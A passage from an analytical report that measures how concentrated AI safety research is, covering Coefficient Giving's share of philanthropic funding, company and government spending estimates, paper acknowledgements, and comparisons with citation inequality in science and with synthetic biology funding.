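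Companies do not seem to cite themselves unusually often in public comments to regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that about half of the comments from businesses cited material from the commenter's own organization. The odds of self-citation were twice as high for universities and 2.78 times as high for government bodies. The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves most, as an earlier study of public health comments had found. They warn that self-citations are easier to detect in comments that cite more research, which may inflate the figures for universities and government. Comments to a regulator also serve a different purpose from research papers.

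Self-citation is unlikely to explain the companies' citation lead in generative AI. If each of their 1,527 papers cited ten earlier papers from the same company, 15,270 of their 119,845 citations would be self-citations. Removing those, but none of the universities' self-citations, would lower the companies' share from 60 to 57 percent.

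## What share of the funding comes from one philanthropy

Coefficient Giving provided about 72 percent of the philanthropic funding for AI safety recorded in the best available list for 2025. Its share for 2026 should be about 54 percent if funders follow their plans. The share probably falls below half if the total also includes spending by companies, governments and universities. Only about 5 percent of safety papers at the large machine learning conferences acknowledge its support. These figures differ because each has a different denominator.

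### Estimates up to 2024

One early tally, first published in 2023 and later updated, used funders' public grant databases. For 2023, it lists about $46 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which then mainly distributed the investor Jaan Tallinn's money. It also lists about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects. Open Philanthropy gave 57 percent of the three funders' total.

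The compiler also estimated what four companies (Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and the startup Conjecture) spent on safety by guessing the size of each safety team, multiplying by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover taxes, offices and computing. Doubling was a rule of thumb, chosen between the ratios of total spending to wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (1.6) and Redwood Research (3.3). Including the four companies' spending, about $32 million, lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 41 percent. Adding another $33 million or so in newly announced grant programmes, academic research and individual donations lowers it to 32 percent.

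The field was so small that one new funder could greatly change the share. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million, SFF $7 million and the LTFF $5 million. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave roughly $32 million between February and August, then closed in November when the exchange went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy's share of these funders' total was 62 percent with the Future Fund's grants and 86 percent without them.

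The best-known estimate is in Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024). He wrote that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, and that organizations it supported often received 80 percent of their funding from it. His original post doesn't show a calculation for either number, but he had just helped recommend grants for SFF, so he had probably seen many applicants' finances. The "more than half" estimate also agrees with the grant databases for 2022 and 2023.

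One number covers the whole field, and the other covers only the funder's grantees. Suppose a field receives $100 million. One foundation gives $60 million, its grantees get another $15 million from other donors, and the remaining $25 million goes to organizations it doesn't support. The foundation then provides 60 percent of the field's money but 80 percent of its grantees' money. Todd described a similar situation, in which Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work and other donors had to pay for them.

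One philanthropy can provide a very high share of a single grantee's funding, as it appears to for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the group announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its supporters. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* includes a copy of the grant record, which lists a single grant of $28.7 million over three years from Coefficient Giving, dated September 2025. If the total was close to $30 million, more than 90 percent came from Coefficient Giving.

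The funder's own figures for 2024 are harder to reconcile with Todd's. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published by Coefficient Giving, acknowledges that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures provide a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. It puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024, which implies a total of $450–750 million for AI safety. But *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, only 22 to 37 percent of that total.

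The climate comparison probably uses a broader definition of AI safety, and the $168 million may leave out some policy grants. Published figures for the other large funders suggest a much smaller total. SFF gave $41 million in 2024, the LTFF $5–6 million, and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy less than half of the roughly $60 million it directed in 2025. With the $168 million, these add up to about $245 million, 69 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. The sum omits a few funders, so the true share was probably somewhat lower, but Todd's "more than half" looks right.

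### The totals for 2025 and 2026

The most complete recent list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects, and is one of the smaller funders on its own list. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars, with shares calculated from them:

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026, expected | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
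| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| SFF | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
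| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

With each funder counted separately, the HHI is 0.54 for 2025 and 0.33 for 2026, so the effective number of funders rises from 1.8 to 3.0. Coefficient Giving's share accounts for nearly all of the HHI in both years (0.52 in 2025 and 0.29 in 2026). Even if the other $157 million in 2025 had come from thousands of small donors, the effective number would have been only 1.9.

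Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72 percent in 2025 to 54 percent in 2026, almost entirely because of five funders with no giving listed for 2025. They add $416 million in 2026, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Among the eight funders with figures above zero for both years, Coefficient Giving's share falls only from 72 to 70 percent. It expects to give more than twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, but so do several of the others.

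Some of those five are not really new. Manifund reports that Astralis, a foundation that pools money from more than a dozen donors, raised and spent over $30 million in its first 18 months, so it probably gave something in 2025. If it gave $20 million that year, Coefficient Giving's share was 70 percent. Lightcone Commons is a new system for choosing grants, but much of the money comes from established donors such as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

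In Manifund's July estimates for 2026, Coefficient Giving accounted for 56 percent of the funding, and the effective number of funders was about 2.7. Manifund has since added Astralis, raised its figures for SFF and Lightcone Commons, and lowered Longview's from about $350 million to $200 million.

These estimates are rough, as Longview's figure shows. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* used the running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million in about six months, and doubled the increase to get an annual figure. The November table instead uses a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. If the increase on the website reflected money moved in those months, Longview had nearly reached $200 million by June. Using the older estimate in the November table lowers Coefficient Giving's share to 50 percent.

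### Errors in the list

Money that passes from one funder to another can be counted twice. AISTOF, for example, made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, and Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes grants of its own. Manifund thinks such overlaps hardly affect the overall picture. The 2026 total would fall by less than 1 percent without AISTOF's grants through Manifund, all of BlueDot's grants and about $3 million that the LTFF passed to Lightcone Commons.

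Unpublished grants are a larger problem. By autumn 2026, Coefficient Giving's public database had about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts. Yet Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August alone, and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Manifund found that the database lacked Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to a new alignment organization called Resolution, and more than $70 million to Redwood Research. Combining the public database with Manifund's estimates for the other funders would put Coefficient Giving's 2026 share at only 25 percent.

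The 2025 figure could be wrong in either direction. Manifund's $409 million includes $85 million from a general fund for global catastrophic risks, and some of that money may not be for AI. The share is 67 percent without that fund, and 69 percent using the $351 million that Coefficient Giving itself reports for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Neither change moves the share by more than five points, so "about 70 percent" is a fair summary for 2025.

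A grant counts in full in the year the funder approves it, even if the recipient spends it over several years. The 2025 figure includes all of FAR.AI's $28.7 million, which pays for work until about 2028. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. The figures therefore overstate a funder's share of research costs in a year when it approves large multi-year grants, and understate it in the years that follow. This matters more for Coefficient Giving than for funders that mostly make small, short grants.

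Funders missing from the table make little difference. Manifund mentions but doesn't count the Future of Life Institute, which made $7.1 million in grants in 2025. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 granted that year for international meetings of AI scientists. Adding both lowers Coefficient Giving's 2025 share by about one percentage point. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports just over $1 million in grants over those six months.

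Manifund has also built Trace, a much larger database of grants. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion in grants from more than 700 funders, and by November the database had reached $3.5 billion and 800 funders. Trace is useful for finding small donors, but it isn't an independent check on the bulletin. According to Manifund, AI assigned most of the subject labels, and the totals for funders that don't report their giving are guesses. Trace lists individual grants for only 9 percent of AISTOF's estimated $47 million.

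The 2026 figures also depend on funders keeping their promises. In 2024 Todd named the Navigation Fund, set up by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, as a new donor that might make larger grants. The fund had at one point announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that this money seems never to have arrived, and the announcement is gone from the Navigation Fund's website. If every funder except Coefficient Giving gave half of what Manifund expects in 2026, Coefficient Giving's share would be 70 percent instead of 54.

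### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

Todd's estimate was for Good Ventures, while Manifund's is for Coefficient Giving, which also directs money from other donors. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

It gives no separate figure for AI. If other donors supplied a fifth of the AI money too, Good Ventures provided about $327 million, or 58 percent of the 2025 total. If all $200 million from other donors had gone to AI, Good Ventures' share would have been 37 percent. Since those donors also gave to other causes, the actual share is probably much closer to 58 percent.

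In 2026 Moskovitz, one of the two people behind Good Ventures, also became a funder of SFF's main grant round, where he is paying for $29 million of the recommended grants. He also planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If these gifts are on top of what he gives through Coefficient Giving, and a fifth of Coefficient Giving's AI money again comes from others, he and his wife Cari Tuna provide about $834 million of the $1,852 million, or 45 percent.

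The gap between Good Ventures' share and Coefficient Giving's could grow. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new philanthropy, though it is unsure how much will come or when. Smith (2026) interviewed its chief executive about this prospect in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient Giving was already advising more than 20 individual donors to AI safety in 2025. If new donors follow its advice, Good Ventures' share will fall, but Coefficient Giving's may not.

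Good Ventures' share is the relevant one for someone worried that one couple might stop giving, while Coefficient Giving's share is more relevant to how many groups of grantmakers decide what to fund.

### Adding companies, governments and universities

Philanthropy is only part of what AI safety research costs. With the other sources included,

share = C / (P + L + G)

where C is Coefficient Giving's funding, P is all philanthropic funding, L is what AI companies spend on their own safety research, and G is what governments and universities spend. C and P are roughly known. Nobody seems to have published a reliable current figure for L or G.

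For the share to fall below half, L and G together would have had to exceed $252 million in 2025. In 2026 they need to exceed only $148 million, because other philanthropies expect to give much more.

Companies alone may well spend that much. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety at the generative AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests about 300 people. In the 2023 tally, a safety researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI cost about $600,000 a year, including overheads. Pay has risen since, and Coefficient Giving notes that people it tries to recruit could earn millions a year doing safety work at large AI companies. 300 people would cost $300 million a year at $1 million each, or $900 million at $3 million each.

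Even the higher figure could be too low, because it depends on what counts as safety spending. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to cause harm, but it also makes the product worth buying. A company that counted all this work, including the computing, could report a far larger safety budget than one that counted only its alignment and interpretability teams. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares companies by their publications instead, which avoids guessing at salaries. But publications can't be converted into spending, since one experiment on a large model may cost more than several other papers combined.

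Announcements of public spending are easier to find than totals. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, part of it for regulation and international coordination. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. More recently, the NSF and the American defence research agency DARPA started AI Forge, which Manifund describes as funding university research on interpretability, control and robustness in awards of about $1.5 million.

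Universities also pay for a good deal of safety research without calling it that in their budgets. The 2023 tally put academic spending at about $1 million a year, excluding the NSF programme, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The low end counted only academics connected to effective altruism, while the high end included others.

The conference data suggest that even $64 million would now be too low. In 2026, 804 safety papers at the large conferences had no visible link to a safety organization or funder on the tracker's list. If each cost $200,000 in salaries and computing, which is only a guess, the total was $161 million. Adding that to the philanthropic total would bring Coefficient Giving's 2026 share to just below half, before counting frontier labs' spending.

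The table shows how the share falls under these rough assumptions:

| Money included | Coefficient Giving's share, 2025 | 2026, expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropies on Manifund's list | 72% | 54% |
| Also $300 million from companies | 47% | 46% |
| Also $300 million from companies and $100 million from governments and universities | 42% | 44% |
| Also $900 million from companies and $300 million from governments and universities | 23% | 33% |

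Coefficient Giving plausibly provided between a quarter and a half of the funding in both years. It is still the largest single source in 2025 in the first three rows, but in the last row, a lab that spent half of the $900 million would have provided more.

The philanthropic share may be just as important despite the wider total. A lab's safety budget pays the lab's own employees, and an independent group such as Redwood Research can't ordinarily apply for it. For a non-profit looking for money, the relevant total is closer to the one in the first row.

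### Funders that fit more than one category

The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest funder to classify. It is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders, runs its programme on AI resilience. Legally it is a philanthropy, but its wealth depends on the success of a frontier lab, so someone measuring how much funding is independent of the labs would leave it out.

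Coefficient Giving is expected to provide 54 percent of philanthropic funding in 2026, or 62 percent if the OpenAI Foundation is excluded. Excluding the foundation also lowers the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 2.4. Counting the foundation's money as company spending instead of philanthropy doesn't change Coefficient Giving's share of all funding.

The $250 million is also one of the weakest figures in the table. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, and Manifund assumed more would follow. By November the foundation had not published a list of the grants. Its programme covers model safety, but also biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people, so part of the money may go to work that most of the studies of AI safety papers would exclude. If the foundation gives only $130 million, Coefficient Giving's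 share would be 58 percent.

Joint funds cause a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and others. Britain's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute, has a similar mix of backers. Manifund notes that nobody has published how much each backer contributed, so an analyst can't divide the money between companies, governments and philanthropies.

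Companies also give things other than money. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power worth, by its own estimate, $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, more than SFF gave in 2025. Manifund leaves it out of the table, presumably because researchers can't pay salaries or rent with it.

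### Whom the papers thank

Acknowledgements are the other way to measure a funder's share. In the conference tracker, 120 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 acknowledge Open Philanthropy. The next philanthropic funders are the LTFF, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

Here too the share depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Papers thanking Open Philanthropy, as a share |
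| --- | --- |
| All safety papers whose text the tracker's makers obtained (about 2,300) | 5% |
| Safety papers linked to an organization or funder on the tracker's list (about 600) | 20% |
| All mentions of the three philanthropies above (138) | 87% |

The 87 percent figure is most comparable to the 72 percent share of philanthropic money, because both compare Open Philanthropy only with other philanthropies. But the 87 percent figure covers just three of them, and a paper can acknowledge more than one. The 5 percent figure has no equivalent in the money table, because its denominator includes papers that universities, governments and companies funded.

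Counting acknowledgments also doesn't measure how much a funder paid. A paper counts once whether Open Philanthropy covered the whole project or one student's summer stipend. If all papers cost the same and Open Philanthropy had paid an average of half the cost of the 120 papers, it would have funded about 2.6 percent of the conference research.

The count is probably too low in other ways, because much of Coefficient Giving's money doesn't go to the kind of research that appears at these conferences. In 2025 it spent $157 million on technical AI safety, which was 45 percent of the $351 million it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. In 2024 it spent $46 million on technical AI safety, or 27 percent of the $168 million it committed to the same three areas. Other grants it described paid for policy research at think tanks, data on AI progress, online courses and career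 changes. A civil servant who takes a BlueDot course may later make important decisions about AI, but is unlikely to write a conference paper that acknowledges the funding.

Money for research can also pass through an organization before it reaches the author. Coefficient Giving supports MATS, which supports trainees, who may thank only MATS. General support for a non-profit pays for salaries and rent, and employees don't usually thank the donor who funds their salaries. SFF gave several times as much as the LTFF in each year from 2023 to 2025, but the tracker's makers don't name SFF among the most thanked funders. One likely reason is that many SFF grants go to organizations, while the LTFF often paid individual researchers directly.

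The figures also come from different periods. Conference papers appear months or years after the grants that fund them, so many of the 120 papers must come from grants made before 2025, when Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving was much smaller. The $1 billion expected for 2026 can hardly have affected the count yet.

A public agency that funds computer science in general could have supported many of the papers without being on the tracker's list. So the tracker can show that Open Philanthropy is the most thanked philanthropy on the list, but not whether it is the most thanked funder of AI safety research.

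Adding papers by Coefficient Giving's grantees gives a rough idea of how many the count misses. MATS led 48 papers in the tracker. If none of them acknowledged Open Philanthropy, including them would raise its total from 120 to 168, which is 7 percent of all safety papers and 28 percent of the linked ones. Adding papers from FAR.AI, Redwood Research and other grantees would raise it further, though these organizations also have other donors. An analyst could get a more accurate count by matching the grant database to authors' affiliations and assigning each grant to the years it covered.

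## How unequal science and AI research ordinarily are

In most of science, a minority of papers receives most of the citations, and a few institutions publish far more than the rest. A high concentration figure for AI safety therefore means little without a figure for an ordinary field to compare it with, and the two may differ only because analysts calculated them differently.

### What makes a comparison fair

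A fair baseline uses the same unit, credit rule and citation window as the figure compared with it, and comes from a field of similar size.

The choice of unit alone can determine how unequal research appears. *Trends in the production of scientific data analysis resources* gives a Gini coefficient of 0.91 for the number of publications per institution in MEDLINE, the medical database. Kozlowski and colleagues found a Gini of between 0.60 and 0.70 for citations per paper across science, including uncited papers. Comparing a Gini for AI safety papers with the one for medical institutions would wrongly suggest that AI safety is remarkably equal. The rule for crediting joint papers matters as much, since it can change a company's share of a paper's citations from all of them to none.

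The share of papers that go uncited depends on how long citations are counted. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) covers more than 27 million papers. About 40 percent of the natural science and engineering papers from 2005 had no citations after two years, while 27 percent of those from 2002 had none after five. The Google Scholar counts behind the labs' share of safety citations have no fixed citation window, so they aren't comparable with either number.

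Comparable size is the hardest condition to meet. The eleven institutions that Strauss and colleagues compared can't have an HHI below 0.09, even if they share citations equally, while the 703 institutions in the study of AI bias research could have one as low as 0.001. Kim and colleagues showed in simulations that scarce citations also make small fields look unequal, so they compared fields using samples of 30,000 articles and 30,000 citations from each field and year. This removed most of the differences between health, the social sciences, and mathematics and computer science, though mathematics and computer science stayed slightly more concentrated on most measures.

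The conference tracker has only 2,328 AI safety papers from eight years, too few for samples of that size. An analyst would instead have to take smaller samples from the comparison field, for example by repeatedly drawing 2,328 papers from all of machine learning and checking how often they are as concentrated as AI safety.

### How citations spread across papers

Larivière and colleagues measured what percentage of papers it takes to account for 80 percent of the citations received within two years. A higher percentage means citations are more widely spread.

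| Field | 1990 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 24% | 33% |
| Natural science and engineering | 23% | 28% |
| Social sciences | 19% | 28% |

The 2005 figure for the humanities was 7.2 percent, probably in part because scholars there often cite books, which the database did not cover. Citation concentration did not fall steadily. In medicine and natural science, it rose from the 1960s until about 1990.

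Kim and colleagues dispute what the decline means. After they corrected for the growing number of papers and citations, most of the apparent change between 1996 and 2014 disappeared, except in health before about 2006. Both descriptions can be accurate. More papers receive citations than in 1990, but mainly because there are more citations in total, and researchers don't seem to have become less drawn to famous papers. The corrected version is the one to use when comparing AI safety with a much larger field.

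Small literatures are about as unequal as large ones. *Three decades of recombinant human growth hormone research* covers roughly 790 papers on treating children who were born small, and reports a citation Gini of 0.69. Removing the five most-cited papers lowers it only to 0.657. Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals*, found a Gini of about 0.66 among the papers that a single institution publishes in a year and 0.58 among those in a single journal. *Science deserves to be judged by its contents, not by its wrapping* gives lower values, from 0.395 to 0.532, for three biomedical journals with a three-year window. A Gini of about 0.7 across AI safety papers would therefore be ordinary.

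Citations may become more concentrated as a field grows very large. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers, and measured how each year's new citations were spread across papers, including older ones. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the citations. At 50,000 papers a year they received 11.9 percent, and at 100,000 they received 16.7 percent. Chu and Evans think that readers who face too many new papers fall back on well-known ones.

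This looks like the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found in their simulations, where growth makes a field appear more equal. But Kim and colleagues include uncited papers, and Chu and Evans appear to leave them out. In the engineering data, the bottom half of papers had 43.7 percent of the citations when the field was smallest, which would be impossible if many of them had none. If every paper had one citation, the bottom half would have 50 percent, so most of these papers probably had only one or two. Citation counts could differ more once papers had more citations, which may explain part of the later rise in inequality.

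A field's age is another possible explanation, because small, new fields may explore several directions before they settle on a canon. Chu and Evans consider this in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, and they still found an effect of field size after allowing for the passage of time.

By these standards AI safety is a small field, with about 1,000 papers in 2026 at two large conferences, or roughly 9,000 a year in ETO's much broader corpus. Chu and Evans predict that the rank correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000. It would be unusual for a field of this size if the same safety papers stayed the most cited year after year, and it would be fairly easy to check whether they do.

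### Why people can become more unequal while papers do not

*Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (Times Higher Education, 2021) describes Nielsen and Andersen's study of 26 million articles. The most-cited 1 percent of authors in the natural, health and agricultural sciences received 14 percent of citations in 2000 and 21 percent in 2015.

This is compatible with citations spreading out across papers, which Andersen also found in a study with Kozlowski. Kozlowski and colleagues explain the difference by how much each author publishes and how often authors work together.

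Suppose ten researchers write ten papers in each of two years, and each year's papers receive 100 citations in total. In the first year everyone works alone, and the papers receive 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0 citations. In the second year citations are spread more evenly: four papers receive 15 each, two receive 10 and four receive 5. But one senior researcher writes one of the four most-cited papers alone and co-writes the other three, each with one colleague.

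| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top paper's share of citations | 30% | 15% |
| HHI across papers | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Top author's share, fractional counting | 30% | 37.5% |
| Top author's share, whole counting | 30% | 41% |

The same thing seems to have happened on a large scale. According to Times Higher Education, the top 1 percent rose as collaboration increased and author lists grew longer, and the most-cited scientists also published more. Nielsen and Andersen addressed two of the obvious objections by calculating the top authors' share with both counting methods and repeating the calculation on samples no larger than the one for 2000.

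Their study offers little evidence about computing, however. An earlier version of their tables has only 15,087 papers in computer and information sciences, against 9.6 million in clinical medicine. Computing seems to be the only field listed where citation concentration among authors fell, by 7 percent. The paper count may be so low because much of computer science appears at conferences, and I would not be surprised if fuller data gave a different result.

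### Universities and companies in AI research

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) provides a baseline for organizations from about 77,000 journal and conference papers on AI published from 2012 to 2021. Almost 4,000 universities wrote 67,800 of the papers, with a median of four each. Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua, MIT and Peking University each wrote more than 500, a little under 1 percent of the total, and the ten most productive universities together wrote at least 6 percent. By ETO's figures, AI safety research, broadly defined, is spread about as widely across organizations as AI research in general, with about 1 percent of papers from Carnegie Mellon and at most 8 percent from the top ten.

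Companies are few in these data, but their papers receive many citations. Papers with only company authors averaged 83.6 citations, papers with both company and university authors about 70, and papers with only university authors about 17. The three groups were nearly equal in 2012, and the gap opened afterward. In electrical engineering, company papers averaged 7.4 citations and university papers 8.3, so the gap isn't general to engineering.

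Google accounts for much of the companies' lead. It wrote about one in seven of the company-only papers and received nearly 60 percent of their citations. Without Google, the company average falls from 83.6 to 41.3 citations per paper, and without the three leading companies it falls to 24.3, which is still above the universities' average. One Google paper, which introduced the language model BERT in 2018, had more than 15,000 citations, about an eighth of the total for all company-only papers. At five major conferences, the median company paper had five citations, the same as the median university paper. But companies produced more of the very highly cited papers.

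Later data show a similar lead for industry-funded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas found that these had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funding. The averages they report imply about 6.7 million citations in total, but they say they collected about 2.3 million, so the ratios between the groups are safer to use than the absolute numbers.

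The table puts these results next to those of Strauss and colleagues, with shares calculated from the published counts and averages:

| Papers | What counts as a company paper | Companies' share of papers | Companies' share of citations | Citations per paper, relative to the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI journals and conferences, 2012–2021 (Färber and Tampakis) | Any company author | 7% | 24% | 4.3 times |
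| Five major AI conferences (Färber and Tampakis) | Any company author | 19% | 31% | 2.0 times |
| Ten AI conferences, 2018–2022 (Gnewuch and Ruas) | Industry funding | 10% | 22% | 2.6 times |
| Generative AI other than safety, eleven institutions (Strauss and colleagues) | Company authors' fraction of the credit | 29% | 59% | 3.6 times |
| Safety, the same eleven institutions (Strauss and colleagues) | Company authors' fraction of the credit | 37% | 66% | 3.4 times |

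The shares vary widely because the samples differ, but in every row company papers receive between two and a little over four times as many citations as other papers. The figure for safety is well inside that range.

In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared AI conference papers by where their authors worked. Industry-only papers from 2015 were 74 percent more likely than academic ones to be in the most-cited tenth after five years. Industry teams kept their lead over academic teams whose authors had similar citation records, so having stronger authors doesn't fully explain it. Academic teams combined earlier work in more unusual ways, which Liang and colleagues treat as a sign of novelty.

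Liang and colleagues also found that industry teams favour other industry teams' papers more than academics favour academic ones, which they call an "industry bubble". Gnewuch and Ruas found the reverse when they looked at industry funding. Different definitions probably explain some of the disagreement, since a university team with a Google grant counts as academic in the first study and industry-funded in the second. If researchers at frontier labs cite one another heavily in safety papers, Liang and colleagues' result suggests this would be normal for AI companies.

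Companies produce a much larger share of AI models than of papers. Liang and colleagues counted 25 state-of-the-art models from industry teams in 2022 and two from academic teams. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* quotes Stanford researchers' finding that industry produced over 90 percent of notable frontier models in 2025. Researchers who study these models, including safety researchers, have to cite their developers.

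### How much of the labs' share in safety is ordinary

The best available test compares safety with other research within Strauss and colleagues' sample, because the institutions, credit rule and source of citations stay the same. The first column below shows the generative AI citation totals minus the safety citations. The figures are approximate.

| Institution | Share of other generative AI citations | Share of safety citations | Safety, with the missing OpenAI paper |
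| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 38% | 18% | 13% |
| OpenAI | 7% | 19% | 44% |
| Anthropic | 1% | 23% | 16% |
| Microsoft and Meta | 13% | 7% | 5% |
| Six universities | 41% | 34% | 23% |

The five companies receive 59 percent of the citations outside safety and 66 percent of those within it. Nearly nine tenths of their safety share is therefore what one would expect from their position in generative AI, or about three quarters if the missing OpenAI paper is included.

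The three frontier labs' share of citations is somewhat more specific to safety. They have 46 percent of citations outside safety and 60 percent within it, or 72 percent if the missing paper is included. Their share outside safety is therefore between two thirds and three quarters of their share within it.

The individual labs' shares of safety research still differ greatly from their shares elsewhere. The combined share looks ordinary partly because Google's weaker position in safety offsets the much stronger positions of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of that contrast may arise because Strauss and colleagues gathered each company's papers differently.

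Färber and Tampakis found that, up to 2021, papers with a company author supplied about 7 percent of all the AI keywords they matched and almost the same percentage of the keywords on AI ethics. Companies were therefore about as involved in ethics as in AI generally. This is only weak evidence that companies' role in safety is ordinary, because ethics is a different subject from safety and keywords measure participation rather than citations.

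The general figures also give a benchmark for AI safety research as a whole. If the frontier labs write a tenth of safety papers, the highest share the conference data suggest, and have the usual company advantage of 2.0 to 4.3 times as many citations per paper, they would receive 18 to 32 percent of all safety citations. If their measured share were half, that advantage would not fully explain it, unless the labs' web publications, which the conference data omit, accounted for the difference.

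## How concentrated other young fields have been

One funder supplied about 72 percent of the philanthropic money recorded for AI safety in 2025. In solar geoengineering, another small and contested field, the largest philanthropy has supplied about 20 percent. The evidence on papers is much weaker, and it does not suggest that AI safety research comes from unusually few organizations. Nobody appears to have measured AI safety and another young field by the same method, so any comparison must rely on studies that counted different things.

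### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biologists design genetic parts and put them into cells, for example to make yeast or bacteria produce a drug. The field began to grow quickly around 2004, and several teams have since mapped its literature.

For *Synthetic Biology* (2012), Oldham, Hall and Burton searched Web of Science for four phrases, including "synthetic biology" and "synthetic genome". They found 1,255 publications through 2011, by 2,934 authors at 682 organizations. Berkeley, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, Harvard and MIT published the most. The study ranks the leading authors and organizations but doesn't give their shares, which should be possible to calculate from its public data.

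Shapira, Kwon and Youtie (2017) provide the best evidence on funders in *Tracking the emergence of synthetic biology*. Their broader search found 8,064 publications from 2000 to 2015, by more than 25,000 authors at 3,700 organizations. They, too, give no shares for individual authors or organizations, but they examined the acknowledgements in 4,250 journal articles from 2009 to 2015. Of these, 3,405 named at least one funder.

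The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was the most frequently acknowledged funder. It was named in about 750 articles, or 22 percent of those that name a funder and 18 percent of all 4,250. The top 20 funders appear in 70.6 percent of the articles that name a funder, and adding the next ten raises this only to 74.7 percent. These articles name 2.6 funders on average, so the funders' shares overlap, and the NIH receives only about 8 percent of all acknowledgements.

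The leading funder is different when funders are ranked by money. Shapira and colleagues cite an estimate by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, that American public agencies gave synthetic biology about $820 million from 2008 to 2014. The defence agency DARPA supplied three fifths of it but is not among the five most thanked funders. The NIH probably supports a lot of biology that nobody labels as synthetic biology until the paper appears, so a tally of dedicated programmes doesn't include it.

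DARPA's share also depends on which countries the total includes. Britain had put more than £200 million into the field by 2015, the European Union's research programme an estimated €86 million, and the Netherlands a reported €60 million. Adding these at the exchange rates of the time lowers DARPA's share from 60 percent to below 40 percent, and the total still leaves out China, Japan and several European countries.

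Articles that list the NIH as a funder made up 18 percent of the 4,250 articles but received about 30 percent of the citations. They had about 20,500 citations by May 2016, and the averages that Shapira and colleagues report imply a total of about 68,400 for all the articles. Most of the NIH-funded articles probably list other funders too, so their citations can't be credited to the NIH alone.

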